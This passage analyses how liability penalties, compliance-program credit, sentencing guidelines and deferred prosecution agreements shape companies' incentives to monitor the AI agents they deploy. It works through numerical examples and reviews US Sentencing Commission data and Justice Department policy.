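Suppose a company uses an agent that could cause $1 million of harm, and the company must pay a $2 million penalty if the authorities detect the harm. Without monitoring, the chance of harm in a year is 10 percent, and the authorities have a 20 percent chance of detecting any harm that occurs. The company therefore has a 2 percent chance of paying $2 million, an expected liability of $40,000.

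Monitoring costs $10,000 a year. It cuts the chance of harm to 6 percent but raises the chance of detection to 60 percent. The company's chance of paying therefore rises to 3.6 percent and its expected liability to $72,000, which brings its total expected cost to $82,000 with monitoring included. Society would gain from the monitoring, because expected harm would fall from $100,000 to $60,000 at a cost of $10,000. But the company would be $42,000 worse off, so it will not monitor.

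Now suppose companies that monitor pay only $0.5 million. Expected liability with monitoring falls to $18,000 and the total cost to $28,000, which is less than the $40,000 cost of not monitoring.

The table also includes a cosmetic program, which costs $2,000 and changes neither the harm nor the chance of detection. The last column shows what happens if the company gets the same reduction for this program as for real monitoring.

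| What the company does | Cost of program | Chance of harm | Chance of detection | Expected total cost if every company pays $2m | Expected total cost if companies with a program pay $0.5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10% | 20% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Real monitoring | $10,000 | 6% | 60% | $82,000 | $28,000 |
| Cosmetic program | $2,000 | 10% | 20% | $42,000 | $12,000 |

The $0.5 million penalty gets the company to monitor, but gives it too little reason to invest in prevention or use the agent less, because a company that monitors still causes $60,000 of expected harm a year and pays only $18,000 for it.

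Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend a mixed rule, with a high penalty for companies that fail to monitor and a reduced but still substantial one for those that do. The reduced penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of detection under good monitoring, or $1 million divided by 0.6, which is about $1.67 million. The high penalty can be set at the harm divided by the chance of detection without monitoring, which gives $5 million. Under these penalties, the company's expected cost is $70,000 with monitoring and $100,000 without, the same as the cost to society in each case. Monitoring cuts the penalty by two-thirds, but the company still pays, on average, for all the harm it causes, which it would not do under a safe harbor that removed liability altogether.

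The argument also depends on how easily harm stays hidden. If the harm always came to light, a penalty of $1 million would cost the company $100,000 a year without monitoring and $70,000 with it, so the company would monitor even without credit. Arlen and Kraakman agree that ordinary strict liability is enough where the authorities can easily detect the wrong. Many failures by AI agents are easy to detect. PocketOS's founder knew about the deleted database within minutes, and the car rental firms found out when customers arrived at the counter. An agent that unfairly rejects older job applicants is harder to catch, since each applicant sees only their own rejection. The company's own monitoring may be the only way to discover the pattern, so credit could make a real difference to whether the company monitors.

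Once monitoring has revealed a harm, the company has to decide whether to report it. Suppose it pays $0.5 million if it reports and $2 million if it stays silent and the authorities find out. It can expect to save money by reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25 percent. Arlen and Kraakman criticized the 1991 US sentencing guidelines partly because a large firm might get only half off its fine for reporting and cooperating. Such a firm would stay silent unless it thought the chance of discovery was at least 50 percent.

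They also recommend separate credits for monitoring and reporting where courts might make mistakes. If a company must do everything right to earn any credit, one that doubts its employees will report problems may give up on monitoring too. But with separate credits, if full credit goes only to companies that report before the government finds out, some will spend too much on monitoring so they can report first.

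### Can courts tell real monitoring from the cosmetic kind?

Giving a cosmetic program the same credit as real monitoring would undermine this scheme, because a company could save money by choosing the cosmetic one. In the example, the cosmetic program costs $12,000 a year, compared with $28,000 for real monitoring, and prevents no harm.

The company will choose real monitoring only if courts expose cosmetic programs often enough. Each time a court does so, the company pays $2 million instead of $0.5 million. The company has a 2 percent chance of being caught causing harm, so its expected penalty would rise by $30,000 if courts always exposed the cosmetic program. That program saves $16,000 compared with real monitoring, so courts have to expose it more than about 53 percent of the time to make it the worse choice. With Arlen and Kraakman's penalties of $1.67 million and $5 million, the threshold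 is about 52 percent.

Krawiec, in *Organizational Misconduct* (2005), doubts that courts can judge a company's oversight well. They may demand too much monitoring or too little, and they may misjudge whether a company met the standard they set. Above all, she argues, companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, such as an ethics code, training sessions and a hotline. Courts also see a program only after it has failed to prevent misconduct, and even good programs sometimes fail. She concedes that a court with enough time and money could tell a good program from an imitation, but thinks nobody is willing to provide them.

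Krawiec expects companies to pay for ineffective programs and then receive lower penalties for harm that those programs did nothing to prevent. Arlen and Kraakman justify the lower penalty on the ground that monitoring makes detection more likely. A cosmetic program does not, so the company in the example would pay $0.5 million when its chance of detection still called for $5 million. Krawiec also thinks that credit makes the credibility problem worse, since employees generally know when a program is for show.

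She suspects that such rules last because powerful groups like them. A compliance program costs a company much less than changing how it does business, and lawyers, consultants and trainers earn money from the programs. She also disputes the assumption that misconduct mostly involves employees acting against their employer's wishes. Some organizations benefit from misconduct and tolerate it, and in those, better supervision of employees doesn't address the problem. Arlen later gave this problem more weight. *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (Arlen and Kahan, 2017) argues that prosecutors should order a company to reform its program only where its managers had personally benefited from tolerating wrongdoing or from weak policing.

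Arlen and Kraakman anticipated the objection about information eight years earlier. On their account, a court only has to ask whether the company left out some measure that was worth its cost, as under the Learned Hand formula, and doesn't have to work out the ideal program. Often the answer is obvious. The full penalty can also rest on a rough estimate, provided it is high enough. In their view, even a badly defined duty to monitor produces some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

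The last of these points does not answer Krawiec, because a badly defined duty may produce only cosmetic monitoring. The first is stronger, particularly for AI agents. Arlen and Kraakman observe that courts can judge recording equipment more easily than human effort. Much of the oversight of an agent is logged, so a court can see that a supervisor approved two hundred actions in ten minutes, or that nobody opened an alert for a week. Logs are less useful for showing that a more attentive supervisor would have caught the mistake.

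Raising the penalty for cosmetic programs would reduce the share of them that courts have to expose. If a company with an exposed cosmetic program paid $4 million, twice what a company with no program pays, courts would have to expose only about 23 percent of such programs to make real monitoring the cheaper choice. However, courts may also mistake a real program for a cosmetic one. Under the original penalties, companies would do better to drop real monitoring if courts made this mistake more than about 22 percent of the time. With the $4 million penalty, that limit falls to less than 10 percent, so the higher penalty works only if courts rarely make this mistake.

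Krawiec would keep strict liability and reward results. A company would earn a lower penalty by reporting a violation and cooperating, which shows that its program found something useful. It would also get an evidentiary privilege, a rule that stops the authorities from using the company's own monitoring findings against it. A court would then not need to judge the program's quality.

Arlen and Kraakman reject the privilege. They doubt that companies would trust prosecutors to ignore what they know, and some privileges would also keep the evidence out of cases against the guilty employees. If the government has to find each violation without the company's help, the chance of detection stays low and the penalty has to be very high, often more than the company owns. Krawiec replies that courts routinely exclude evidence in criminal cases, and that rules based on a duty to monitor also need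 very large penalties. For AI agents, a privilege that covered the logs in private lawsuits could also deprive the victim of the best evidence of what the agent did.

Both sides of the dispute would reward companies for reporting problems. Reporting is easier to verify than the quality of an oversight program, because a court needs to know only what the company disclosed and when. But reducing liability only for reporting would not help a company whose good monitoring found no problem before an accident. It also may not persuade a company to start monitoring if the company could stay ignorant of problems instead.

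### When there are two companies

If only one company is involved, the only question is whether credit for better oversight makes it more careful. But when a deployer and a developer are both involved, a rule that improves the deployer's oversight may weaken the developer's. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) examine this problem with a mathematical model that compares "operator liability", under which the deployer pays for the harm, with "developer liability".

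The deployer in the model is an expert, such as a doctor or an architect, who can choose a safe option or a riskier one that might injure a third party. The riskier option is usually not worth taking without more information, so the expert can buy a recommendation from an AI system. Sometimes the recommendation is a hallucination, which rests on false information and is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

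De Chiara and colleagues assume that the developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but that the expert cannot see how much it has spent. Everyone knows the technology's baseline accuracy, which is its accuracy without that spending. If someone is hurt, the expert's reputation may suffer no matter who pays. They also assume that both companies can pay for all the harm they cause.

Under operator liability, the deployer checks the recommendation when checking is worth the cost, and takes the risk only when that is justified. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it will not have to pay for any harm and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see.

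Developer liability gives the developer a reason to invest, but it distorts the deployer's choices. If the deployer has little reputation at stake, it follows a favorable recommendation without checking, since the developer will pay if the recommendation is wrong. A deployer that worries about its reputation may check a system that is too inaccurate to be worth using at all. It may also refuse to use a system that would be worth using with checks, because it knows it would not bother to check.

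De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the deployer liable can be better than holding the developer liable only if it leads the deployer to check the system and the checking is worth its cost. Otherwise, it gives up the developer's investment without gaining worthwhile checks. Developer liability is always better when the system's baseline accuracy is high enough, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

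In one of the paper's numerical examples, the risky option is worth 4 to the deployer and has a 30 percent chance of causing harm of 20, plus a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. The paper's formulas imply that a liable deployer would check whenever between about 14 and 89 percent of recommendations rest on sound information. But holding the deployer liable is better only up to about 65 percent. Above that, the developer's investment is worth more than the deployer's checks, though the checks are still worthwhile.

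De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule close to one that gives a deployer with good oversight a smaller share of liability. Under their rule, the deployer pays unless it checked the system, in which case the developer pays. The rule encourages checking, sometimes too much of it, and leaves fewer situations in which plain operator liability is better. Operator liability can still be better when baseline accuracy is in the middle range, the deployer has little reputation to lose, and a court can verify that a check took place but not what it found.

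In that last situation, the deployer can check the system, discover that the recommendation is unreliable, follow it anyway and leave the developer to pay. This is the two-company version of a cosmetic program. Even when a court can see the check's result, the deployer can benefit from checking poorly. For low-risk activities, it may go ahead whatever the check finds, and it pays only if the check revealed the error. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. A check that catches 90 percent of errors shifts $2,000 of expected liability to the developer, while one that catches only 10 percent shifts $18,000. The deployer would therefore be willing to pay more for the worse check. A rule for dividing liability has to consider both how well the deployer checked and what it did with the result.

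Better checking by the deployer can also make the developer less careful. A liable developer pays only for errors that the deployer's check misses. If the check catches 80 percent of hallucinations, a small improvement in accuracy saves the developer 80 percent less than it would without the check. Sometimes that is efficient, because preventing an error is less worthwhile when the deployer can catch it cheaply. But De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer may cut its spending on accuracy too far.

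They also consider a fixed split of the loss. Increasing the deployer's share makes it check more carefully but leads the developer to invest less, so the best split depends on whether the checking or the investment matters more. This conflict would disappear if customers could see the system's true accuracy, because the developer could then charge more for a better system. Making the deployer liable would then lead both companies to make the right choices. Reliable public testing of AI agents would therefore strengthen the case for making deployers pay.

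De Chiara and colleagues' simplified model has a single developer and a person who reads one recommendation before acting on it. This is closer to a deployer approving each of an agent's actions in advance than to one reviewing logs after thousands of actions. The model also leaves out most contracts between the two companies. In practice, an indemnity can shift the cost a court assigned to the developer back to the deployer, which would remove much of the developer's reason to invest.

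### Companies that cannot pay

All of these incentives depend on a company being able to pay what it owes, and many cannot. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study of organizations convicted of federal crimes from 1984 to 1990, which found that more than a third lacked the money to pay for the harm they had done.

Credit gives such a company little reason to monitor. In the earlier example, monitoring cuts a $2 million penalty to $0.5 million. If the company's total assets are $600,000, then without monitoring it has a 2 percent chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $12,000. With monitoring its expected cost is still $28,000, so it will not monitor. The reduction changes its decision only if its assets exceed $1.4 million.

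Removing all liability for companies that monitor would give this company a stronger incentive to do so, since it would then pay only the $10,000 for monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that rules of this type may have an advantage where firms might be insolvent. But if harm occurred despite the monitoring, the victim would get nothing from a company that could have paid $600,000.

Another suggested remedy is to inspect monitoring programs and fine companies with poor ones before any harm occurs. For monitoring to be worthwhile for the company in the example, the expected cost of failing to monitor must rise by at least $16,000 a year. If inspectors visited one company in four each year, a fine of a little over $64,000 would be enough, and the company could pay it. Inspections can't enforce a duty to report harm, though, because there is nothing to report until harm happens.

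The developer could also cover what the deployer cannot pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005) on manufacturers whose customers injure other people. Making only the customers liable works well if they can pay in full and can see how safe the product is. If they cannot pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer liable for the shortfall. For example, if the loss were $1 million and the deployer had only $600,000, the developer would owe the remaining $400,000.

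A developer in that position has a reason to care how its customers supervise their agents. It might build in logging and approval steps, or require customers to carry insurance. It might also charge small companies more or refuse to sell to them. It would sometimes pay damages for poor oversight it had no practical way to prevent.

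## How often does a compliance program reduce a company's sentence?

Credit for good oversight can change what a company does only if the company expects to receive it. Since November 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have recommended a lower fine for convicted companies that had an effective compliance program. In the first thirty years, judges gave 11 companies that reduction.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, writes the guidelines, and Chapter Eight covers companies and other organizations. The judge normally calculates the fine range the chapter recommends but may impose a different fine.

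### How chapter eight sets a fine

Under federal criminal law, a company is generally vicariously liable for crimes committed by its employees and other agents. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (November 2025 edition) defines an agent as an individual authorized to act for the organization, so the term does not cover an AI agent.

The judge first orders the company to repair the harm, usually by repaying its victims in full. A compliance program can lower the fine but not the amount the company must repay.

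The calculation starts with a base fine, which measures how serious the crime was. It is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain from the crime, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table that rises with the offense level. In the 2025 edition that table runs from $8,500 to $150 million. (A company that existed mainly to commit crimes skips all this and loses everything it owns.)

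The judge then works out the culpability score.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score for every company | 5 |
| Managers took part in the crime, condoned it or willfully ignored it | +1 to +5 |
| Similar misconduct in the past ten years | +1, or +2 if within five years |
| The crime violated a court order or a condition of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| Effective compliance program at the time of the crime | −3 |
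| Reported the crime promptly, before an investigation was imminent, then cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −5 |
| Cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −2 |
| Accepted responsibility only | −1 |

Only one of the last three reductions can apply. The points for managers' involvement rise with company size, from one point for a company with ten employees to five for one with 5,000.

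Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. These are 0.05 and 0.20 for a score of zero or less, and they rise to 2 and 4 for a score of ten or more. Multiplying the base fine by each gives the bottom and top of the recommended range. The judge chooses a fine within that range, adds any profit from the crime that the company has not given up, and may reduce a fine that the company cannot pay.

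### What the program's three points are worth

In the 2025 table, offense level 28 carries a base fine of $10 million. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective November 1, 2026, adjusts the table for inflation, raising the level 28 fine to $15 million and assigning $10 million to level 27. The older figures still apply to crimes committed before that date.

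| What the company did | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the score | 5 | 1.00 and 2.00 | $10m to $20m |
| Accepted responsibility | 4 | 0.80 and 1.60 | $8m to $16m |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | 3 | 0.60 and 1.20 | $6m to $12m |
| Had an effective program | 2 | 0.40 and 0.80 | $4m to $8m |
| Had an effective program, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05 and 0.20 | $0.5m to $2m |
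| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05 and 0.20 | $0.5m to $2m |

An effective program alone cuts the range by 60 percent, which is more than cooperation does. Self-reporting cuts it by at least 90 percent. Once this company has reported itself, the program doesn't reduce the range any further, because every score of zero or less has the same multipliers, though the judge can treat a score below zero as a reason to choose a lower fine within the range. The program is valuable to such a company mainly because it may help the company discover the crime early enough to report it.

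Large companies get proportionally smaller reductions. If a firm has 5,000 employees and a senior executive took part in the offense, its score starts at 10 and its fine range at $20 million to $40 million. Self-reporting lowers the score to 5 and halves the range, the discount that Arlen and Kraakman thought too small to persuade a firm to come forward. A compliance program without self-reporting would lower the score by three points and the range by only 30 percent, and the executive's involvement usually disqualifies the firm from that reduction.

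### What an effective program requires

Section 8B2.1 of the guidelines defines an effective program. The company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and obedience to the law. At a minimum, it has to do seven things:

- set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime
- have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior person responsible for it, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board
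- make reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of illegal or similar conduct out of positions of authority
- train directors, managers, employees and, where appropriate, other agents
- monitor and audit for crime, evaluate the program periodically, and run a channel for reporting concerns without fear of retaliation
- enforce the program with incentives and discipline
- respond to any crime it detects and change the program to prevent another

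A company must also assess its risks periodically and adapt its compliance program to them. For example, a company whose salespeople can set their own prices needs procedures against price-fixing.

These requirements are broad, and small companies can meet them informally. A manager of a small firm can train staff at ordinary meetings and monitor them by walking around. Ignoring industry practice or government standards counts against any company, and so does repeating similar misconduct. But under the guidelines, a crime does not by itself prove that the program was ineffective, since even a generally effective program will sometimes miss a crime.

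### How a company loses the credit

A company with a good program still loses all three points if it learns of the crime and then unreasonably delays telling the authorities, though it may take a reasonable time to investigate first.

A company also normally loses the sentence reduction for its compliance program if a director, a top executive, the head of a unit with at least 200 employees, or someone responsible for the program took part in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of the crime. Willful ignorance here means failing to investigate when a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have. That is easier to prove than willful blindness under the hacking statute.

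The rule is less strict for companies with fewer than 200 employees. If a senior person was involved in the offense, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies to a company of any size if a less senior manager, such as a plant or sales manager, was involved. Before 2004, small companies automatically lost the credit if a senior person was involved.

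In 2010 the Commission added an exception that can let a company keep the credit even when top executives were involved in the crime. The person who runs the compliance program must report directly to the board or one of its committees, and nobody who runs the program can have been involved. The program must also have detected the crime before anyone outside the company did or was reasonably likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly.

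Suppose the finance chief of the 5,000-employee firm commits fraud. The head of compliance discovers it and tells the board's audit committee, and the company promptly reports it, cooperates and accepts responsibility. The company's score falls from 10 to 2, and its fine range falls from $20–40 million to $4–8 million. If the head of compliance had reported only to the finance chief, the company would still have received the five-point reduction for self-reporting, but not the three-point reduction for its program.

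### The Commission's numbers

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, by Commission staff members Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), reviews the guidelines' first thirty years. From fiscal year 1992 through 2021, federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations, and 11 of them received the reduction for having a compliance program.

That comparison makes the credit look rarer than it is, because more than half of the 4,946 organizations could not have received it. The fine calculation does not apply to environmental crimes (24 percent of the cases), import and export crimes, or most food and drug crimes. Judges can also skip it when a company clearly cannot pay. They applied it to 2,421 organizations, and about one in 220 of those received the credit. About 1.5 percent of the 2,421, or roughly 35, received the five-point reduction for self-reporting.

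The review also reports that 89.6 percent of the organizations had no compliance program. The remaining 10.4 percent are 398 organizations, which implies that the Commission had this information for about 3,800 of the 4,946.

About 70 percent of these organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and only 6.4 percent had 1,000 or more. The median fine was $100,000, but a few very large fines pulled the average above $9 million.

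Of the 11 companies that received the credit, six had fewer than 50 employees, and seven also received extra points because managers had been involved in the crime or tolerated it. All 11 accepted responsibility, and nine also received the two-point reduction for cooperating. None had reported itself, so the 2010 exception, which normally requires a prompt report, probably explains none of the credits. The seven companies whose managers had been involved in the crime or tolerated it presumably persuaded the judge that their programs were effective anyway. The court files do not describe the programs in enough detail for Grilli and colleagues to explain why they qualified.

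The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* counts 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025, the latest year with annual figures. Of these, 36 went through the fine calculation, and one of the 36 received credit for its compliance program. The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* reports that none of the 36 received the reduction for self-reporting, 15 received the reduction for cooperating, and 14 received only the point for accepting responsibility.

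| | Fiscal years 1992–2021 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations sentenced | 4,946 | 110 |
| Went through the fine calculation | 2,421 | 36 |
| Received program credit | 11 (0.5%) | 1 (2.8%) |
| Received the five-point reduction for self-reporting | 1.5% | 0 |
| Received extra points for managers' involvement | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Had fewer than 50 employees | 70.4% | 65.7% |
| Had 1,000 or more employees | 6.4% | 19.4% |
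| Median fine | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The percentages for credits, self-reporting and managers' involvement cover only organizations that went through the fine calculation. One credit among 36 cases is too few to show that judges have become more generous. The change in the organizations' size is clearer, since the U.S. Sentencing Commission's detailed tables show that large organizations' share of cases was three times as high in 2025 as over the earlier period.

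### Were the judges too strict?

The number may be 11 because many convicted companies had good programs that judges refused to recognize. If so, a large share of companies with programs should have received no credit for them, and the judges' reasons should show that they required more than section 8B2.1 does.

The first prediction seems to hold. If programs were as common among the 2,421 organizations in the fine calculation as among the rest, about 250 of them had one. With eleven credits given, only about 4 percent of those programs would have earned credit. A convicted company with a program and a $10 million minimum fine could then expect to save about $250,000 on average, which would not pay for much monitoring at a large firm.

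But the 398 programs only had to exist before sentencing, whereas the credit requires a program that was already effective when the crime took place. Companies have good reason to adopt one between the crime and sentencing. If a company with at least 50 employees still has no effective program at sentencing, the judge must impose probation and may order the company to create one. Some of the programs may also have been cosmetic.

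The forfeiture rules could also explain many of the refusals, which would then reflect strict guidelines and not necessarily strict judges. More than half of the companies in the fine calculation received extra points for managers' involvement. For many of them, the rules barred credit or required the judge to presume that the program was ineffective.

The statistics do not record why a judge refused credit. The 2025 table has only two groups, companies with an effective program and companies with no program, so it cannot show how many had a program that the judge found inadequate. The count of 11 also excludes partial rewards. A judge may choose a lower fine within the range for a company that met some of the conditions for credit, without changing the company's score.

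### Does a conviction show that the program failed?

Another explanation is that good programs prevent most serious crimes, so the companies that reach sentencing are mainly those with bad programs or none. Judges could then treat programs fairly and still rarely reduce a sentence because of one. If so, convicted companies should have fewer and worse programs than similar companies with clean records.

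Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective compliance program may contribute to prosecutions, and point out that 89.6 percent of convicted organizations had none. But the Commission's data do not show how many law-abiding firms also lack one. Most of the convicted organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and a plumbing firm with 20 workers may have no formal program whether or not it breaks the law. If 90 percent of law-abiding firms of the same size and industry also lacked one, the figure would be no evidence that programs prevent crime. If only 50 percent did, it would be considerable evidence, though careful managers might be responsible for both the program and the clean record.

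The high rate of managers' involvement fits this explanation better. A compliance officer is unlikely to stop a crime that the owner wants to commit, and the guidelines treat such involvement as the opposite of the culture they require. The high rate also fits Krawiec's objection that some organizations tolerate misconduct because they benefit from it.

### Do companies with good programs avoid sentencing?

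The remaining explanation is that prosecutors may regularly keep companies with good compliance programs from reaching a sentencing judge. Since 1999, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's program when they decide whether to charge it. They can decline the case, or defer the prosecution while the company carries out agreed reforms.

If this is right, convicted companies should be mostly small, with few programs and few self-reports, and for most of the period they were. Good programs should also turn up among the companies that prosecutors spared. The Commission cannot check that, because it counts only organizations convicted of a federal crime. It collects no data on deferred prosecution agreements or on non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file no charges.

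Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, has asked the Commission to include these agreements in its data. It counted 73 in fiscal year 2015, when courts sentenced 181 organizations, and 14 in fiscal year 2023, when courts sentenced 113. The 2015 total was the highest in 25 years, largely because of a special program for Swiss banks. Even in 2023, a slow year, prosecutors made more of these agreements than the number of times judges gave a company credit for a compliance program in three decades. However, prosecutors agree to them for many reasons, and the number of agreements doesn't show how many of the companies had good programs beforehand.

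The share of convicted companies with a compliance program stayed below 20 percent until fiscal year 2018 but reached 58 percent in fiscal year 2021. The share could have risen even if prosecutors were removing companies with good programs and leaving those with cosmetic ones, because programs were also spreading through the economy. The number of compliance officers in the United States rose from about 198,000 in 2011 to 291,000 in 2021.

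This explanation is the most favorable to compliance credit because it means companies get a larger reward, and get it earlier. It is also the hardest to apply to AI agents. When a customer sues over an agent's mistake, there is no prosecutor who could drop the case in recognition of the deployer's good oversight program. The court would have to evaluate the program, and sentencing judges have left little record of how to do that.

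### Why the data fit all three explanations

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the difficulty. The number of companies that break the law despite having good programs changes from row to row, but judges give exactly 11 credits in every row.

| Explanation | Companies with good programs that break the law | Of these, companies that reach sentencing | Companies that receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
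| Judges are strict | 250 | 250 | 11 |
| Good programs prevent most crimes | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Prosecutors spare companies with good programs | 500 | 11 | 11 |

The Commission's statistics record only what happened at sentencing. To learn whether programs went unrewarded because judges were strict or because the programs were bad, a researcher would need to know how good those programs were when the crimes took place. To distinguish effective prevention from lenient prosecution, the researcher would need records of the companies that prosecutors declined to charge or made agreements with, and a comparison group of companies that never broke the law. The explanations could all be partly true, and their importance may have changed over thirty years.

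The U.S. Sentencing Commission and the Justice Department could provide the missing information, but neither has a stated plan to collect all of it. The Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) announces a broad evaluation of the guidelines ahead of their fortieth anniversary but does not name chapter eight or compliance programs.

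## Do companies reform under deferred prosecution agreements?

Many companies avoid conviction by promising a better compliance program, regardless of how good their old one was. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps that promise and meets the other terms. Researchers have counted what companies promise in these agreements but know much less about whether the companies change.

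### How an agreement runs

Prosecutors file the charge in court and leave it pending, often for three years. The company admits a written statement of facts, pays a penalty, may compensate victims, and agrees to cooperate with investigators. It also promises a compliance program with certain minimum elements. It may report on its own progress or have to pay for an independent monitor, who examines the program, recommends changes and reports to prosecutors.

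At the end of the term, prosecutors either ask the court to dismiss the charge or declare that the company broke the agreement. The Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) states that Boeing's agreement left this decision to prosecutors' discretion and gave them six months after the term ended to make it. If they declared a breach, they could prosecute Boeing on the original charge and use its signed admissions as evidence. Boeing could still plead not guilty despite those admissions, and the department's timeline of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that it did so in January 2023, two years after admitting the conspiracy.

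A non-prosecution agreement contains similar promises but usually leaves no judge with a dismissal to approve.

### Existing programs and promised ones

According to *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2018), prosecutors consider both the compliance program a company had at the time of the crime and the improvements it made afterwards. An existing program may have deterred other crimes or helped to uncover this one, which is why Arlen and Kraakman would reduce the penalty. A program promised after the crime deserves credit only for the harm it will prevent, and prosecutors usually have to give that credit before they know whether it will prevent any.

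Giving companies credit for promised reforms can also discourage them from acting early. Suppose a compliance program costs $100,000 a year, and a company has a 2 percent chance each year of facing charges. If the company expects the same leniency for starting the program after it is charged, it can wait, with about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without paying for the program.

Boeing's 2021 deferred prosecution agreement mainly rewarded improvements made after the crime. The company had no central compliance department when the crime took place, and it appointed its first global chief compliance officer in May 2020.

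### The current policy on charges

The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, revised in May 2025, set out three possible outcomes.

| What the company did | What it could expect |
|---|---|
| Reported the crime voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | No prosecution, but it gives up its profits from the crime and compensates victims |
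| Cooperated and fixed the problem, but its good-faith report did not qualify as voluntary or aggravating circumstances called for a criminal settlement (a "near miss") | Normally a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, no monitor, and a fine 75 percent below the bottom of the guidelines range |
| Met only some of the conditions | Prosecutors choose the type of settlement, its length and whether to require a monitor; the fine falls by at most 50 percent |

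Prosecutors can decline to charge a company even when there are aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm, widespread misconduct or a similar criminal case in the past five years.

On March 10, 2026, the department adopted a similar policy for all its corporate criminal cases. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the new policy replaced the separate policies of individual divisions and local US attorneys. According to National Law Review, the discount for a near miss is now between 50 and 75 percent, and some companies that first reported to a regulator can still qualify for leniency. Davis Polk notes that repeat offenders can still avoid charges if prosecutors agree. LexBlog places deferred prosecution agreements in the third group of outcomes, alongside guilty pleas.

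The Criminal Division's 2025 policy already stated that the division "will decline" cases against companies that meet every condition. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* nevertheless describes this near-guarantee of no charges as a change from a "presumption".

Under the 2025 policy, a company could avoid charges even if it had no effective program at the time of the crime, because it can put one in place afterwards as part of fixing the problem. An earlier program can still help the company report in time and can lower the fine. In the earlier sentencing example, a company that cooperated and accepted responsibility had a fine range starting at $6 million, and would pay $1.5 million after the 75 percent discount. With an effective program at the time of the crime, its range would have started at $0.5 million, and it would pay $125,000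 after the discount.

### When prosecutors require a monitor

Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) to weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and its interference with the business. They must consider whether a crime that significantly affects US interests might recur, whether a regulator can supervise the company instead, how good the company's compliance program is now, and whether the company has tested its controls. Galeotti also required a cap on monitors' hourly rates and a budget that prosecutors approve. The company nominates three to five candidates, and the department chooses among them.

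The department also began reviewing its existing monitorships in 2025, according to Mondaq. Under the 2026 policy, companies that report themselves and cooperate fully do not get a monitor, Debevoise & Plimpton writes.

Without a monitor, prosecutors rely more on the company's own account. Galeotti points out that when the agreement ends, senior executives must personally certify, under penalty of law, that the program is effective. That gives them a reason to be careful, but the certification comes too late to correct a weak program during the term. He also prefers relying on existing regulators, which works better for banks than for many companies that use AI agents, because those companies may have no regulator that inspects how they supervise the agents.

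### What companies promise

Armour and colleagues examined the 329 settlements, including guilty pleas, that federal prosecutors made with public companies from 2001 to 2018 and whose text they could obtain. Of these, 115, or 35 percent, gave the board of directors some new duty, but only four required a board committee on compliance. Ninety-six created positions that reported to the board. In 71 settlements, mostly over foreign bribery, the same paragraph authorized the executives in charge of compliance to report to the board or another independent body.

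They also cite a count by Wulf Kaal and Timothy Lacine of deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 1993 to 2013. Of these agreements, 31 percent had terms affecting the board and 8 percent required new board committees. Kaal and Lacine did not count guilty pleas, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

Brandon Garrett, one of Armour's co-authors, found that only 54 of 254 agreements from 2001 through 2012, or 21 percent, required companies to find out if their programs worked.

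These counts all measure what the agreements required, so they can't show whether companies carried out the terms or whether misconduct fell as a result. An agreement may also omit requirements for the board because the company already had a suitable committee.

Armour and colleagues found that public companies that had faced a Justice Department case were much more likely than others to create a compliance committee in the next two years, although prosecutors almost never demanded one. This suggests that prosecution changes how companies organize themselves. But a scandal might have the same effect without a deferred prosecution agreement, and a new committee may not prevent any crime.

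### Do companies offend again?

In December 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the Justice Department had no measures of how well deferred and non-prosecution agreements worked, and recommended that the department develop some. Without them, the department could not show whether the agreements had succeeded or failed. Langevoort (2017) wrote in *Cultures of Compliance* that agreements still imposed reforms in the "apparent belief" that this would make repeat offenses less likely.

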